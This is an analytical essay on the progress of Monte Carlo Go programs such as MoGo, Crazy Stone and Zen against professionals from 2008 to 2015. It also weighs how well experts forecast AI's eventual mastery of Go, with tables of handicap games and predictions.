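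The later evidence that Grace collected is firmer. The 2008 experiment with MoGo and FatMan started MoGo at 64 playouts a move and FatMan at 1,024, settings at which they were about equally strong, and found that each doubling added about 100 Elo points. MoGo used its playouts better, so it needed only a sixteenth as many as FatMan, a difference of four doublings. Pachi, tested in 2011, also gained less and less from each doubling, and gained even less on clusters of computers that lack fast shared memory and have to exchange their results over a network.

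Diminishing returns should be expected, because halving the random error takes four times as many playouts, and adding playouts does not reduce their systematic error. Even so, tree search was a large change from the hand-written programs, which could not use more time until a person wrote better rules. A tree search uses extra time automatically, by making its averages more exact and by reading further along the lines that matter. A programmer could now make a program stronger by buying faster hardware or waiting for it to be developed.

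Faster processors alone improved the programs slowly. If one amateur dan is worth 230 Elo points, doubling the computing power adds a little under half a stone, so processors that double in speed every two years add about a fifth of a stone a year. Grace estimates that hardware accounted for around half of all progress in Go, which averaged about one stone a year. For that to be true at dan level, computing power would have had to double roughly every year, so the programmers must have moved to machines with more processors as well as faster ones. They certainly did so for the matches against professionals.

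### The first games against professionals

In March 2008 MoGo played Catalin Taranu, a Romanian 5-dan professional, in Paris. In the full-board game it had nine handicap stones and started on 256 processor cores, but the cluster failed early and MoGo had to run on four cores for a time. It killed one of Taranu's groups and still seemed to be ahead at move 200. Taranu then started a ko fight, in which each player has to make a threat elsewhere before recapturing. A second, larger ko revived his dead group and won him the game.

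That August MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, an 8p, with the same nine stones, on a supercomputer with 3,200 cores. Müller lists it as the first win at that handicap. Four weeks later Crazy Stone beat Kaori Aoba, a 4p, with eight stones on a machine with eight cores. These are most of the full-board games against professionals that computer-go.info lists for the two years:

| Date | Program | Cores | Professional | Handicap stones | Games won by the program |
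|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | MoGo | 256, at times 4 | Taranu, 5p | 9 | 0 of 1 |
| August 2008 | MoGo | 3,200 | Kim, 8p | 9 | 1 of 1 |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone | 8 | Aoba, 4p | 8 | 1 of 1 |
| September 2008 | MoGo | 800 | Kim, 8p | 7 | 0 of 2 |
| September 2008 | MoGo | not given | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 7 | 0 of 1 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | 8 | Aoba, 4p | 7 | 1 of 1 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | 640 | Chou, 9p | 7 | 1 of 4 |
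| February 2009 | MoGo | 640 | Shih Chin, 2p | 7 | 0 of 2 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | 640 | Li-Chen Chien, 1p | 6 | 1 of 2 |
| February 2009 | Many Faces | 32 | James Kerwin, 1p | 7 | 1 of 1 |
| August 2009 | Many Faces | 32 | Kim, 8p | 7 | 0 of 1 |
| August 2009 | Zen | 8 | O Meien, 9p | 7 | 0 of 1 |
| November 2009 | Zen | not given | Aoba, 4p | 6 | 0 of 1 |
| December 2009 | MoGo | 64 | Chun Poong Jho, 8p | 6 | 0 of 1 |

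By Wedd's conversion rules, MoGo's win over Kim corresponds to a strength between 1 kyu and 1 dan, and Crazy Stone's win at seven stones to just under 1 dan. Müller also puts the programs of 2006 to 2008 at about 1 dan. The losses also fit these estimates, since a 1-dan program should usually lose to a 9p at seven stones.

The improvement over the hand-written programs was large. Many Faces allows a fairly direct comparison because Fotland had switched it to Monte Carlo search. In 2005 it needed a 15-stone handicap to beat a 13-year-old of perhaps 6 dan, which converts to about 9½ kyu. Its win over Kerwin in February 2009 converts to about 1 kyu, a gain of eight stones in a little over three years. Müller's estimate for the programs before 2006 is higher, at about 5 kyu, which would make the gain to 1 dan five stones. Either figure is well above the average of one stone a year, and the gain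 came after years of little visible progress.

Most of this gain probably came from the new method, not the supercomputers. MoGo's machine against Kim had 400 times as many cores as Crazy Stone's, or more than eight doublings. At 100 Elo points per doubling, that should have been worth nearly four stones, yet the two wins indicate almost the same strength. Two games can't settle the matter, and Crazy Stone may have been the better program, but the supercomputer clearly wasn't needed to reach that strength. Many Faces also did respectably on a machine with only two cores, winning three of five even games against players of 3 to 5 kyu in a human tournament in September 2008.

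On the small board, programs could already win even games. MoGo won one of three games against Taranu in March 2008. (According to Computer-go.info's table, the cluster worked only in the game MoGo won, but according to the site's match report, it also worked in one of the losses.) In August 2009 MoGo also won one of three games against Fan Hui, the 2-dan professional who lost to AlphaGo six years later. In the game he lost to MoGo, Fan repeated the opening of the previous game and tried to improve on his own play at move 13.

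A week earlier, on 22 August, Chou had lost a 9 by 9 game to Fuego, an open-source program from the University of Alberta running on 80 cores. He won the other of their two games, and had earlier beaten MoGo in all four of their even 9 by 9 games in Taiwan. In *Fuego*, Enzenberger, Müller and colleagues call the program's win over Chou the first by any program against a top professional on the 9 by 9 board.

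Human opponents still learned from game to game. At the Taiwan event in February 2009, in every match where both sides won at least one game, the human lost the first game and won the rest. The randomness in MoGo's play made it harder to trap than Handtalk had been, but its general tendencies stayed the same.

### What playouts get wrong

Most of Crazy Stone's losses to GNU Go came in positions that required long, exact reading, which GNU Go's hand-written routines handled easily. In a capturing race, for example, two neighbouring groups each lack two eyes, and the side that fills the other's liberties first captures. A strong player can predict the result by counting liberties, but in a playout both sides fill them more or less at random, so a race that is already decided can look open.

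Any position with only one correct sequence causes the same trouble. Suppose White can save a group with six exact moves, and plays each of them half the time in the playouts. White then plays all six in only one playout out of 64, and the program treats a living group as almost certainly dead. The tree can correct this only if it grows through the whole sequence, but the search gives the first moves few playouts while they seem to lead nowhere. In its first seven-stone game against Kim, MoGo chased a ladder from move 39 to move 73, although the ladder could not work because Kim's chain had an extra liberty.

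Huang and Müller's *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* lists simultaneous fights as another known weakness, including the problem of "two safe groups". If two groups are completely safe but each survives in only 80% of the playouts, both survive in only 64%. An opponent who needs to kill one of them then seems to have a 36% chance, when the true chance is zero. The paper also mentions seki, in which two groups share their last liberties and neither player can fill one without losing their own stones. Careful players leave such a position alone, but in random playouts one side soon fills a liberty and loses its group.

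More computing power could not fix these errors quickly, because the playouts would repeat them at any speed. Bouzy and Helmstetter had already considered the obvious remedy, a separate routine to read out captures before the random games begin. But its results could be out of date after a few random moves, and rerunning it during each game would slow the playouts.

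## The handicap matches of 2008 to 2015 and where their trend pointed

MoGo beat Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap in August 2008. In March 2012, Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, with four stones. At that pace, programs would have been playing 9-dan professionals on even terms before the end of 2014. But the record was still four stones when AlphaGo played Fan Hui in October 2015, so a forecast based on these matches depends heavily on when it was made.

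### From nine stones to four

If we count only opponents of 4p and above, Crazy Stone lowered the record to eight stones in September 2008 and seven that December. Zen lowered it to six in July 2010, five in August 2011 and four in March 2012. The table shows Zen's record games and the games at three or four stones that Zen, Crazy Stone and the Korean program DolBaram played against professionals through 2015. It is based on the list at computer-go.info, and a dash means the list gives no figure for the hardware.

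| Date | Program | Cores | Professional | Handicap stones | Games won by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Zen | – | Chou Ping-Chiang, 4p | 6 | 1 of 1 |
| August 2011 | Zen | 26 | Hayashi Kozo, 6p | 5 | 1 of 1 |
| March 2012 | Zen | 22 | Takemiya Masaki, 9p | 5 | 1 of 1 |
| March 2012 | Zen | 22 | Takemiya Masaki, 9p | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| June 2012 | Zen | – | Joanne Missingham, 6p | 4 | 0 of 1 |
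| June 2012 | Zen | – | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| August 2012 | Crazy Stone | – | Catalin Taranu, 5p | 4 | 1 of 2 |
| November 2012 | Zen | 30 | professionals at an event in Tainan | 4 | 2 of 2 |
| November 2012 | Zen | 30 | Yongil Ha, 5p | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | – | Ishida Yoshio, 9p | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| March 2013 | Zen | – | Ishida Yoshio, 9p | 4 | 0 of 1 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | – | Yoda Norimoto, 9p | 4 | 1 of 1 |
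| March 2014 | Zen | – | Yoda Norimoto, 9p | 4 | 0 of 1 |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | – | Cho Chikun, 9p | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | – | Cho Chikun, 9p | 3 | 0 of 1 |
| May 2015 | Zen | 30 | Shimosaka Miori, 2p | 3 | 0 of 1 |
| 2015 | Zen | – | Chou Ping-Chiang, 6p | 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 2015 | Zen | – | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p; Chang Kai-Hsin, 5p; Yu Li-Chun, 1p | 4 | 1 of 3 |
| November 2015 | DolBaram | – | Lian Xiao, 7p | 4 | 0 of 1 |

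(The table leaves out two games of July 2013, at four and five stones, because the list does not say which of four programs Chou Ping-Chiang beat in them.)

Takemiya had three hours for each game, so he did not lose because of a fast clock. Zen won by 11 points with a five-stone handicap and then by 20 points with a four-stone handicap. According to the British Go Association, Takemiya said afterwards, "I had no idea that computer go had come this far." Zen ran on four PCs with a total of 22 cores, while MoGo had used 3,200 cores to beat Kim.

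Each reduction in the record handicap rests on a single win, which could have been lucky. But the two leading programs won six of their eight four-stone games against professionals in 2012, so Zen's four-stone win over Takemiya was not a fluke.

### Stuck at four stones

Zen, Crazy Stone and DolBaram won two of four of these games in 2013 and 2014, and two of seven in 2015. If they had kept gaining a stone a year from an even chance in March 2012, they would have won about 98% of such games by 2015. Even if they had gained only one stone in all that time, they would have been expected to win 79%, and the chance of their winning two or fewer of the seven games in 2015 would have been about 0.6%.

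Zen's results fell from five wins in six games in 2012 to one in seven over the next three years. The professionals may have prepared better or tried harder, since the program is unlikely to have got worse. The British Go Association doubted how seriously professionals had been taking these exhibition games, and Takemiya's defeats gave the players more reason to try harder. If better preparation or greater effort explains the decline, the early wins overstated the programs' strength, which rose more slowly before 2012 than the record suggests.

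The record stayed flat partly because of the handicaps the organisers chose. In 2013 the Nihon Ki-in, the Japanese professional association, and the hosts of the UEC Cup, a computer tournament in Tokyo, started the Densei-sen, an annual exhibition in which the leading programs played a professional. The handicap was four stones in the first two years, so those games could not have lowered the record. Only two of the games against professionals were at three stones, both in 2015, and the programs lost both. A program that needs one more stone than it is given still wins about a fifth of its games, so two losses are weak evidence of how close the programs were to playing evenly at three stones.

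Zen won with smaller handicaps against amateurs. In June 2013 it beat Takuto Ooomote with three stones, and a year later it beat Kenta Sakakura, whom Wedd puts at about 8 dan, with two stones and 6½ points of komi. The British Go Association calls its June 2013 opponent a top professional, but computer-go.info lists Ooomote as a 9 dan on Tygem, another Go server. If he had been a professional, the record against professionals would already have been three stones, more than two years before AlphaGo's first match.

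Araki (荒木, 2017), in *囲碁に対する2つの情報工学的アプローチ*, a doctoral thesis on Go programming, also found that programs had hardly improved between about 2012 and 2015, and proposed adjusting the playouts to agree more often with expert moves so that progress could resume. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (人工知能学会, 2015) still rated Go programs at about amateur 5 or 6 dan on its poster for Zen's game with Shimosaka, at a time when shogi programs were already a match for professionals.

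### Even games and server ranks

Games without a handicap against strong amateurs avoid the problem of converting handicaps. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6 dan who had won the German championship eleven times, played best-of-five matches against Crazy Stone in 2014 and Zen in October 2015, with an hour per player plus overtime. In both matches, the program won the first game by 1½ points and then lost three in a row.

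Winning two games out of eight corresponds to a deficit of 191 Elo points, a little under one dan. That puts both programs at about 5 dan, in line with the estimate from Zen's games against Takemiya and Missingham. Eight games leave a wide margin of error, and Zen's other results in 2015 varied. It won two of three even games against Wen-Chih Chen, a 6 dan, but lost both its games to Rita Pocsai, a 5 dan.

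Zen's ranks on KGS come from far more games than the handicap results do. Players on the forum Life in 19x19 recorded each promotion. *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* (2010) reported 3 dan in August 2010. *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011) reported 5 dan in June 2011, and *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) reported 6 dan in March 2012. In the 2011 thread, one member recalled that Zen had reached 1 dan only about two years before. By that account, Zen rose five grades in under three years, or nearly two a year.

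Grace found a slower rise, close to one dan a year, by following the single account Zen19. The difference arises partly because the promotions on the forum belong to several accounts with different hardware and time limits. Zen19D reached 5 dan in June 2011 playing at 15 seconds a move, while Zen19S, which gave its opponents 20 minutes plus overtime, reached that rank in January 2012. Taking the highest rank of any account at each date therefore mixes improvements in the program with the effects of faster machines and faster games.

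Zen was ranked 6 dan on KGS in March 2012. At a gain of one dan a year, it would have reached 9 dan, the highest KGS rank, in March 2015. Forum members considered that rank close to professional strength. In the forum poll in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, 22 of the 27 voters expected a program to hold 7 dan consistently within two years. Zen took nearly four years to reach 7 dan at all. Brundage (2016) reports in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that an experimental version, Zen19X, was briefly in the 7-dan range in January 2016, reportedly because its programmers had added neural networks.

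### Extending the line

The forecast from the match record starts with MoGo's nine-stone win on 7 August 2008. Handicaps of n stones are counted as n − ½, as Wedd does. On this scale, MoGo's win is 8½ and an even game is 0. The rate of progress is the number of stones gained since that win divided by the years elapsed, and the remaining handicap divided by this rate gives the time to parity.

For Zen's four-stone win on 17 March 2012, the gain is 8½ − 3½ = 5 stones in 3.61 years, or 1.38 a year. The remaining 3½ stones would take another 2.53 years, until September 2014. The same calculation at other dates gives:

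| Data up to | Record | Stones gained | Years | Stones per year | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2011 | 5 stones | 4 | 2.99 | 1.34 | December 2014 |
| 17 March 2012 | 4 stones | 5 | 3.61 | 1.38 | September 2014 |
| 21 March 2014 | 4 stones | 5 | 5.62 | 0.89 | February 2018 |
| 17 March 2015 | 4 stones | 5 | 6.61 | 0.76 | October 2019 |

Each year that the record stays at four stones makes the projected date 1.7 years later, one year because the count starts later and 0.7 because the average rate has fallen. A forecaster in March 2015 who used only the three years since the Takemiya game would have found a slope of zero and could not have projected a date. A forecaster in 2012 had less data, but the line from 2012 came closer to the date of Lee Sedol's defeat.

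The projected date of parity also depends on which game the line starts from. MoGo beat Chou Chun-Hsun, a 9p, with seven stones in February 2009, though it lost the other three games of that match. A line from that win to the Takemiya game rises by only 0.97 stones a year and reaches parity in October 2015, thirteen months later than the line from the Kim game. A line from Crazy Stone's seven-stone win over Kaori Aoba in December 2008 reaches parity in January 2016, but this later date is mostly an effect of rank, since Aoba was only a 4p. Converting all the opponents to amateur grades by Wedd's rules, with 9 dan as the target, puts parity in August 2014 on the line from Aoba and July 2014 on the line from Kim. Rank doesn't explain the later date on the line from Chou, who had the same rank as Takemiya.

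How a single opponent is classified can change the projected date even more. With data to June 2013 and a record of four stones, the trend line reaches parity in October 2016. Counting Ooomote as a professional, as the British Go Association does, lowers the record to three stones and moves the date to June 2015.

So the method could not have determined the year, but it did make some answers look unlikely. Every line in the table gives less than five years after its last game. In March 2012, when the line gave two and a half years, a 1-dan player guessed that a program's first even win over a professional was ten years away. The guess appeared in *Provocative Question*, a thread begun by the mathematician Ingo Althofer.

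### Yamashita's forecast of 2011

At least one Go programmer, Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote Aya, extrapolated the trend in computer Go as of 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake humans in four years. Brundage, who reports the forecast, gives its target as "superhuman Go" but doesn't say what data or scale Yamashita used.

Both main series give roughly Yamashita's figure of four years. Extrapolating from the handicap record through August 2011 gives parity in a little over three years. Zen's fast account on KGS was at 5 dan in June 2011, four grades below the top rank, and would have needed four years to reach it at Grace's rate of about one dan a year. Yamashita may have calculated the figure differently, but both results show that four years was an ordinary reading of the trend.

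Brundage, writing the day before AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol, counts Yamashita's forecast as one year off, which is fair if the target is beating a top professional. If "superhuman" means reliably stronger than every human, the better date is 2017, and the forecast was two years early. It was a good forecast either way, but partly by luck, because the programs fell behind the trend line after 2012 and AlphaGo then closed the gap in one step. Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise a year before AlphaGo's success, and the calculations for 2014 and 2015 support this.

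### What the line takes for granted

Extending a straight line through these results assumes that whatever produced the past gains will continue at the same rate. Faster computers produced only a small part of those gains. By Wedd's rules, the programs gained nearly five stones between Crazy Stone's win in December 2008, on eight cores, and Zen's in March 2012, on 22. Even if each of Zen's cores was twice as fast, Zen had only about two and a half doublings more computing power than Crazy Stone. At 100 Elo points per doubling, that would account for roughly one stone, and the rest came from better programs.

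A forecast from hardware alone therefore puts an even win much later. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, posted to a mailing list for Go programmers, Robert Hearn estimated that a program would need 32 years to beat any professional in an even game, assuming no improvement in the Monte Carlo technique. He found this surprisingly long, but thought that better algorithms might shorten it by only a decade or so. The figures for MoGo give a similar result. The 8½ stones it needed against Kim come to 1,955 Elo points at 230 per stone, or about 20 doublings of computing power, which would take 29 years at eighteen months each and 39 at two years each. In actual matches, programs closed more than half of that gap in under four years because programmers kept finding improvements.

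In 2012 it was unclear whether Monte Carlo programs would keep improving. Althofer recalled that several programmers had expected the method to reach a limit soon, and that he had agreed until Zen's games with Takemiya made him unsure. In the same discussion thread, gowan still thought programs would need a new approach to play at the level of a 5-dan professional or higher, because nobody had developed a good evaluation function. The programs then stayed at about the same strength for more than three years, and the next large gain did come from a new approach. A trend line could not have predicted the plateau or the later gain, but an argument about the method's weaknesses at least gave a reason to expect the plateau.

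Extending the line also means assuming that the number of people at work stays about the same. Two people developed Zen, probably the strongest program of these years. Yoji Ojima had been writing it since about 2005, and in 2009 Hideki Kato added the software that linked several computers. According to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, they won 25 of the 28 tournaments they entered in 2011. By Brundage's count, 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo. He argues that forecasters could always have expected some progress beyond the trend if a large organisation put new effort, data and hardware into the problem. This is true, but to attach a date they would have had to predict when a company would do so, and the match results contain no evidence on that.

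Finally, counting in stones treats every stone as equally hard to gain, although a stone is worth more Elo points at higher levels. If the five stones gained by March 2012 were worth an average of 200 points each and the remaining 3½ were worth 250, progress at a steady rate in Elo would take 3.2 years instead of 2.5. It would reach parity in May 2015, eight months later than a steady rate in stones would.

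These opponents were also weaker than the best players of the time. Takemiya, Ishida, Yoda and Cho were champions of earlier decades who had kept the rank of 9p. In the forum thread *Mamumamu0413's best rating site ever?*, a member who charted the ratings of Japanese professionals in October 2014 found that they varied so widely within each rank that he called the ranks meaningless as a measure of strength. If the best player in the world was one stone stronger than these veterans, the line from 2012 would reach his level in June 2015, and the line from March 2015 would reach it in early 2021.

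## What experts predicted, and what "ten years away" rested on

Most people who publicly predicted when computers would master Go were answering a journalist's question, voting in a poll or placing a bet, not extending a trend line as Yamashita had in 2011. One worked out on paper how fast a machine would have to be. Their forecasts ranged from under five years to more than a century. They were also predicting different things, from a win over one particular amateur to a win over the best player in the world.

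### A century, a betting market and a $1,000 bet

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and Go fan. Hut thought it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go -- maybe even longer", because a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months.

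Hut was probably right that the programs were weak, especially against someone who studied their habits, but a forecast also needs a rate of improvement. Handtalk's best result by then put it at 7½ kyu by Wedd's rules, 15½ grades below a 9p. Closing that gap in a century would mean gaining one grade every six or seven years. Even from 24½ kyu, its level against a well-prepared opponent, it would mean gaining one grade every three years, whereas the Ing Prize record was improving by about a stone a year.

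The same article gave two reasons to rule out chess methods. David Fotland called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go", and the newspaper calculated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead. These points imply a century-long wait only if nobody finds another method.

Players of the Foresight Exchange, an online game for betting on future events, were more optimistic that summer. Finney (1997), in *Re: Computers and games*, reported that they put the chance of a computer becoming Go champion before 2020 at about 60%, which he took to mean that they did not expect it soon. If that chance is spread evenly over the 22 years, the cumulative probability reaches 50% in April 2016, a month after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The closeness of the dates is partly a coincidence, since the players probably thought the later years more likely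 than the earlier ones, but their forecast was still much better than Hut's.

Also in 1997, Darren Cook, a British software developer, asked Go programmers and others when the first 1-dan program would appear. According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), a blog post by an amateur player, he also asked when a program would beat world champions. John Tromp, a Dutch researcher who was then 1 kyu, thought the answers were too optimistic and wondered whether people would bet $1,000 on them. He offered to bet that he "won't be beaten in a 10 game match before the year 2011", and Cook accepted.

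Their original terms allowed any program on "any hardware you can bring to the playing site". By 2010 that could have meant almost any machine, so, as computer-go.info explains, Tromp accepted a limit of about $5,000 on the hardware's value. They later agreed that Cook could use a remote computer after the first two games. The match had been shortened to seven games, with 90 minutes a side plus overtime. In a poll in the forum thread *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters picked Tromp and 7 picked the computer. Tromp beat Many Faces of Go 4–0 in London that December and won the bet. In January 2012 he lost a rerun against Zen 1–3.

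Together, the two results exaggerate a year's progress, because Tromp faced different programs. Zen was already 3 dan on KGS in August 2010, but its author did not want it to play for the bet. Tromp had also improved, from 1 kyu to European 2 dan. At Grace's average rate of progress for programs, that gave him about two more years before they caught up.

His win therefore says little about whether Cook's respondents had been too optimistic. They were forecasting a 1-dan program, and Zen reached that rank on KGS in 2009, before the bet ran out. (Computer-go.info puts the best programs of 1997 at about 1 kyu, which would have made a 1-dan program look very close. That is hard to square with Handtalk needing 11 stones against trainees of about 6 dan.)

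### Hsu's Deep Blue for Go

Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, gave the most detailed reasons of any forecaster. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, October 2007), he wrote that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years" by the brute-force search that had worked in chess. He was organising a student project at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing to test the idea, so he had an interest in its success. He also knew that such forecasts can go wrong, and opened his article with the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would surpass humans at chess in ten years, when it actually took forty.

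Hsu's first problem was the number of moves. Alpha-beta search reduces the effective number of choices at each turn to about its square root. He wanted to add null-move pruning, in which the program lets one side pass and then searches less deeply than usual. If that side still stands well after its opponent has had two moves in a row, the program stops searching that line, on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good. Hsu expected repeated null-move pruning to reduce the effective number of choices to about its square root again. Go's 200 or so choices would then shrink to fewer than four. Searching twelve moves ahead would mean examining about 8 million positions, compared with 3 billion for chess with alpha-beta search alone.

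The program would still have to find out which groups were alive in each final position. Hsu estimated that determining whether one group was alive could require searching between 1,000 and 1 million positions. A game often has more than ten such groups, and they affect one another. He proposed storing each result and recalculating it only if a later move touched the stones involved. Evaluating the whole board, he thought, might then take no more computation than analyzing a single group.

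Because each evaluation could take up to 1 million positions, he needed a machine about a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He expected newer chips to provide a factor of 100, running 480 of them together to provide another, and ten more years of progress in chip-making to provide a third factor of 100. His gut feeling was that a machine one-hundredth as fast as that would be enough.

Go programmers had already tried part of this plan. Shriver (2007), in *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, brought the article to their mailing list. Erik van der Werf replied that null-move pruning had made his program's searches much smaller but its play consistently weaker. Magnus Persson's program had searched deeper with null-move pruning but become no stronger. Don Dailey's explanation was that the shallower search used in null-move pruning misses threats in Go because they are often indirect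 and distant.

Benjamin Teuber objected that Hsu had ignored the difficulty of judging which groups were alive and of building an evaluation function from those judgments. The first criticism is unfair, since Hsu spent much of the article on that problem. But he said very little about how to turn a list of living groups into a score while the borders are still open.

Hsu also had a hunch that Monte Carlo methods "won't play a significant role" in beating the best players on the full board. One member of the list thought he lost his credibility by saying this. Another defended him, because there was no evidence yet that the methods could do it. In the same discussion, Terry McIntyre wondered whether a program could use learned predictions of professional moves to narrow a Monte Carlo tree search. Coulom replied that Crazy Stone was already doing so.

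AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 months before Hsu's ten years were up, and Ke Jie five months before. His date was about right, but AlphaGo did not use his method. It combined neural networks with the Monte Carlo tree search that he had dismissed, and it did not need his way of working out which groups were alive. The accuracy of his date is therefore not evidence that his reasoning was sound.

### The forecasts of 2014

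In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat Yoda Norimoto, a 9-dan professional, with four handicap stones. Alan Levinovitz, covering the event for *Wired*, asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom answered. "But I do not like to make predictions." The article appeared on 12 May (American Go E-Journal, *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"*, 2014), and the first words of its title came from Good's 1965 article.

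Coulom gave no range or probability for his forecast, which pointed to 2024. He also didn't say which professional the machine would have to beat, though the question followed a game against a 9p. Levinovitz thought ten years might be too optimistic and noted that Hsu had made much the same forecast in 2007. He meant this as a warning about predictions, but Hsu's forecast was for 2017 and still had more than three years to run.

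Some people doubted that a program would ever beat the best professionals. Will Lockhart, director of a documentary about Go, told Levinovitz that the question was still open, and that people who knew how strong professionals were felt less sure than the programmers did.

Two months after the *Wired* article, Schaeffer and two colleagues, all experienced researchers in the field, wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that their programs would "eventually" play as well as human grandmasters. They acknowledged that progress had slowed over the past few years, and a chart in the article showed programs playing at the level of strong amateurs on the full board. They expected further gains from adding a little Go knowledge to the random playouts. They gave no date, so their forecast could hardly be proved wrong, but they correctly expected the winning program to use Monte Carlo tree search.

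Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the long-term risks of AI, based its forecast on a rate of progress. Bostrom put Zen at 6 dan in fast games as of 2012, with programs gaining about one dan a year, and wrote that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. But if a dan means one amateur grade, the same rate would have taken about three years, because by Wedd's rules a 9p is only three grades above a 6 dan. One way to get a decade is to count each of the nine professional ranks as a full dan, although they are only about a third of a stone apart. This would triple the estimate, but it is unclear whether Bostrom did it.

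### From "maybe ten years" to "at least a decade"

A summary of the *Wired* article on the website Big Think made Coulom's estimate sound more certain than it was. Coulom was one programmer and had said "maybe" ten years, but the summary told readers that experts predicted computer dominance in Go was "at least 10 years out".

Big Think also gave as a reason that the moves of top professionals become less predictable as the game goes on. This garbles a study by the cognitive scientist Michael Harré that Levinovitz had described. Harré compared players of different strengths, not stages of a game, and found that moves became more predictable as players improved, up to near-professional level, and then less predictable. Coulom had not given the study as a reason.

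In January 2016 the paper introducing AlphaGo repeated the stronger version of the claim, that people had thought the feat was at least a decade away. Google's announcement on 27 January added to the impression of a sudden breakthrough. In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) listed games computers had already mastered, from noughts and crosses in 1952 to dozens of Atari games in 2014, and presented Go as the one that had "thwarted A.I. research thus far".

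That March, Brundage wrote that people at DeepMind and elsewhere were saying experts had expected to wait another decade or more. The only such expert he named was Coulom, in *Wired*. Some people who repeated the claim may have got it elsewhere, since Bostrom had published a similar figure and ten years is a common guess.

The change in wording matters when we ask how wrong the experts were. "At least a decade", taken literally, means that success within two years was impossible. Suppose instead that Coulom meant a program had an even chance of succeeding by 2024, and that the chance was the same every year. He would then have given success within two years a probability of 1 − 2^(−2/10), or about 13%. Success that early would be a mild surprise, and only weak evidence that he had forecast badly.

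No one has shown that either version rested on a proper survey. Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on the future of computer Go, and thought the claims that success was far off arguably rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". Cook's survey was informal, and it was seventeen years old when Coulom spoke.

In June 2015 phillip1882 (2015) posted an informal poll, *when do you think computers 9 dan?*, asking members of the forum Life in 19x19 to choose the year computers would reach that level. It closed on 3 October 2015, two days before AlphaGo's first game against Fan Hui. Of the 21 who voted, 3 chose 2020, 8 chose 2025, 6 chose 2030 and 4 chose 2035 or later. The median vote was 2025, ten years away. The voters were Go enthusiasts, not a sample of experts, and the poll offered no year before 2020. "9 dan" could mean the top rank on a server or the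 strength of a 9-dan professional. Still, Coulom's figure was not unusual among people who followed the game.

### Who expected it sooner

At a large AI conference in 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program. Bowling, who had led work on a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said five years at most. AlphaGo met even the strictest definition of "superhuman" in 2017.

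Brundage also relays an account by Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, of a gathering of experts about a year before the AlphaGo announcement. The experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress in Go. They didn't predict when anyone would make that effort, but they identified the condition that mattered, which none of the forecasts with dates did.

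Brundage adds that he and others had said on Twitter, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic. He published all this after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, when people had more reason to remember forecasts of early success than forecasts of a long wait. The forecasts of the few optimists he names show that experts disagreed, but neither those forecasts nor Coulom's show what most experts thought.

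### What Coulom had to go on

When Coulom gave his answer, the record handicap had been stuck at four stones for two years. Gaining the remaining 3½ stones in ten years meant gaining 0.35 stones a year, slower than the average since 2008 but faster than the previous two years, which had seen no progress. That was a reasonable estimate for someone who could not tell whether the stall would last.

An estimate based on faster hardware alone would have been similar. At the gain per doubling measured for MoGo, improving by 3½ stones would take about eight doublings of computing power, or 12 to 16 years. Ten years was therefore short enough to require some new ideas, but far fewer than programmers had found between 2006 and 2012. Coulom had spent eight years improving a Monte Carlo program, so he was well placed to judge how hard the next gains would be.

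He also had no large project in view that might change the pace. In a comment on a blog post about the *Wired* article, a reader also guessed ten years but called the date hard to predict because the budget for Go research was so small. (Another reader asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks and reinforcement learning. He expected that such a program would be interesting but not among the best.)

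This defence works only if Coulom was forecasting what small teams would achieve with methods like his own. Levinovitz had asked when a machine would win, whoever built it, so a full answer needed to allow for the chance that a company would spend heavily on the problem, as IBM had done for chess.

### Each forecast against its own target

Each wait in the table ends at the event the forecaster named. Forecasts of beating a professional are measured to Fan Hui's defeat in October 2015, forecasts of beating the best to Lee Sedol's in March 2016, and forecasts of being reliably stronger than all humans to 2017.

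| Forecaster | Made | Target | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | July 1997 | a computer beats humans | 100 years, maybe more | 18.6 years |
| Foresight Exchange players | August 1997 | computer Go champion before 2020 | about 60% likely | happened |
| Tromp | 1997 | no program beats him in a match before 2011 | would bet $1,000 on it | won the bet |
| Hsu | October 2007 | a champion-level machine | within 10 years | 8.4 years |
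| Coulom | March 2014 | a win without a handicap | "maybe ten years" | 1.5 years, or 2 if against the best |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | July 2014 | level with human grandmasters | "eventually" | 1.7 years |
| Bostrom | 2014 | beating the world champion | about a decade | about 2 years |
| Bowling | 2015 | superhuman play | at most 5 years | about 2 years |

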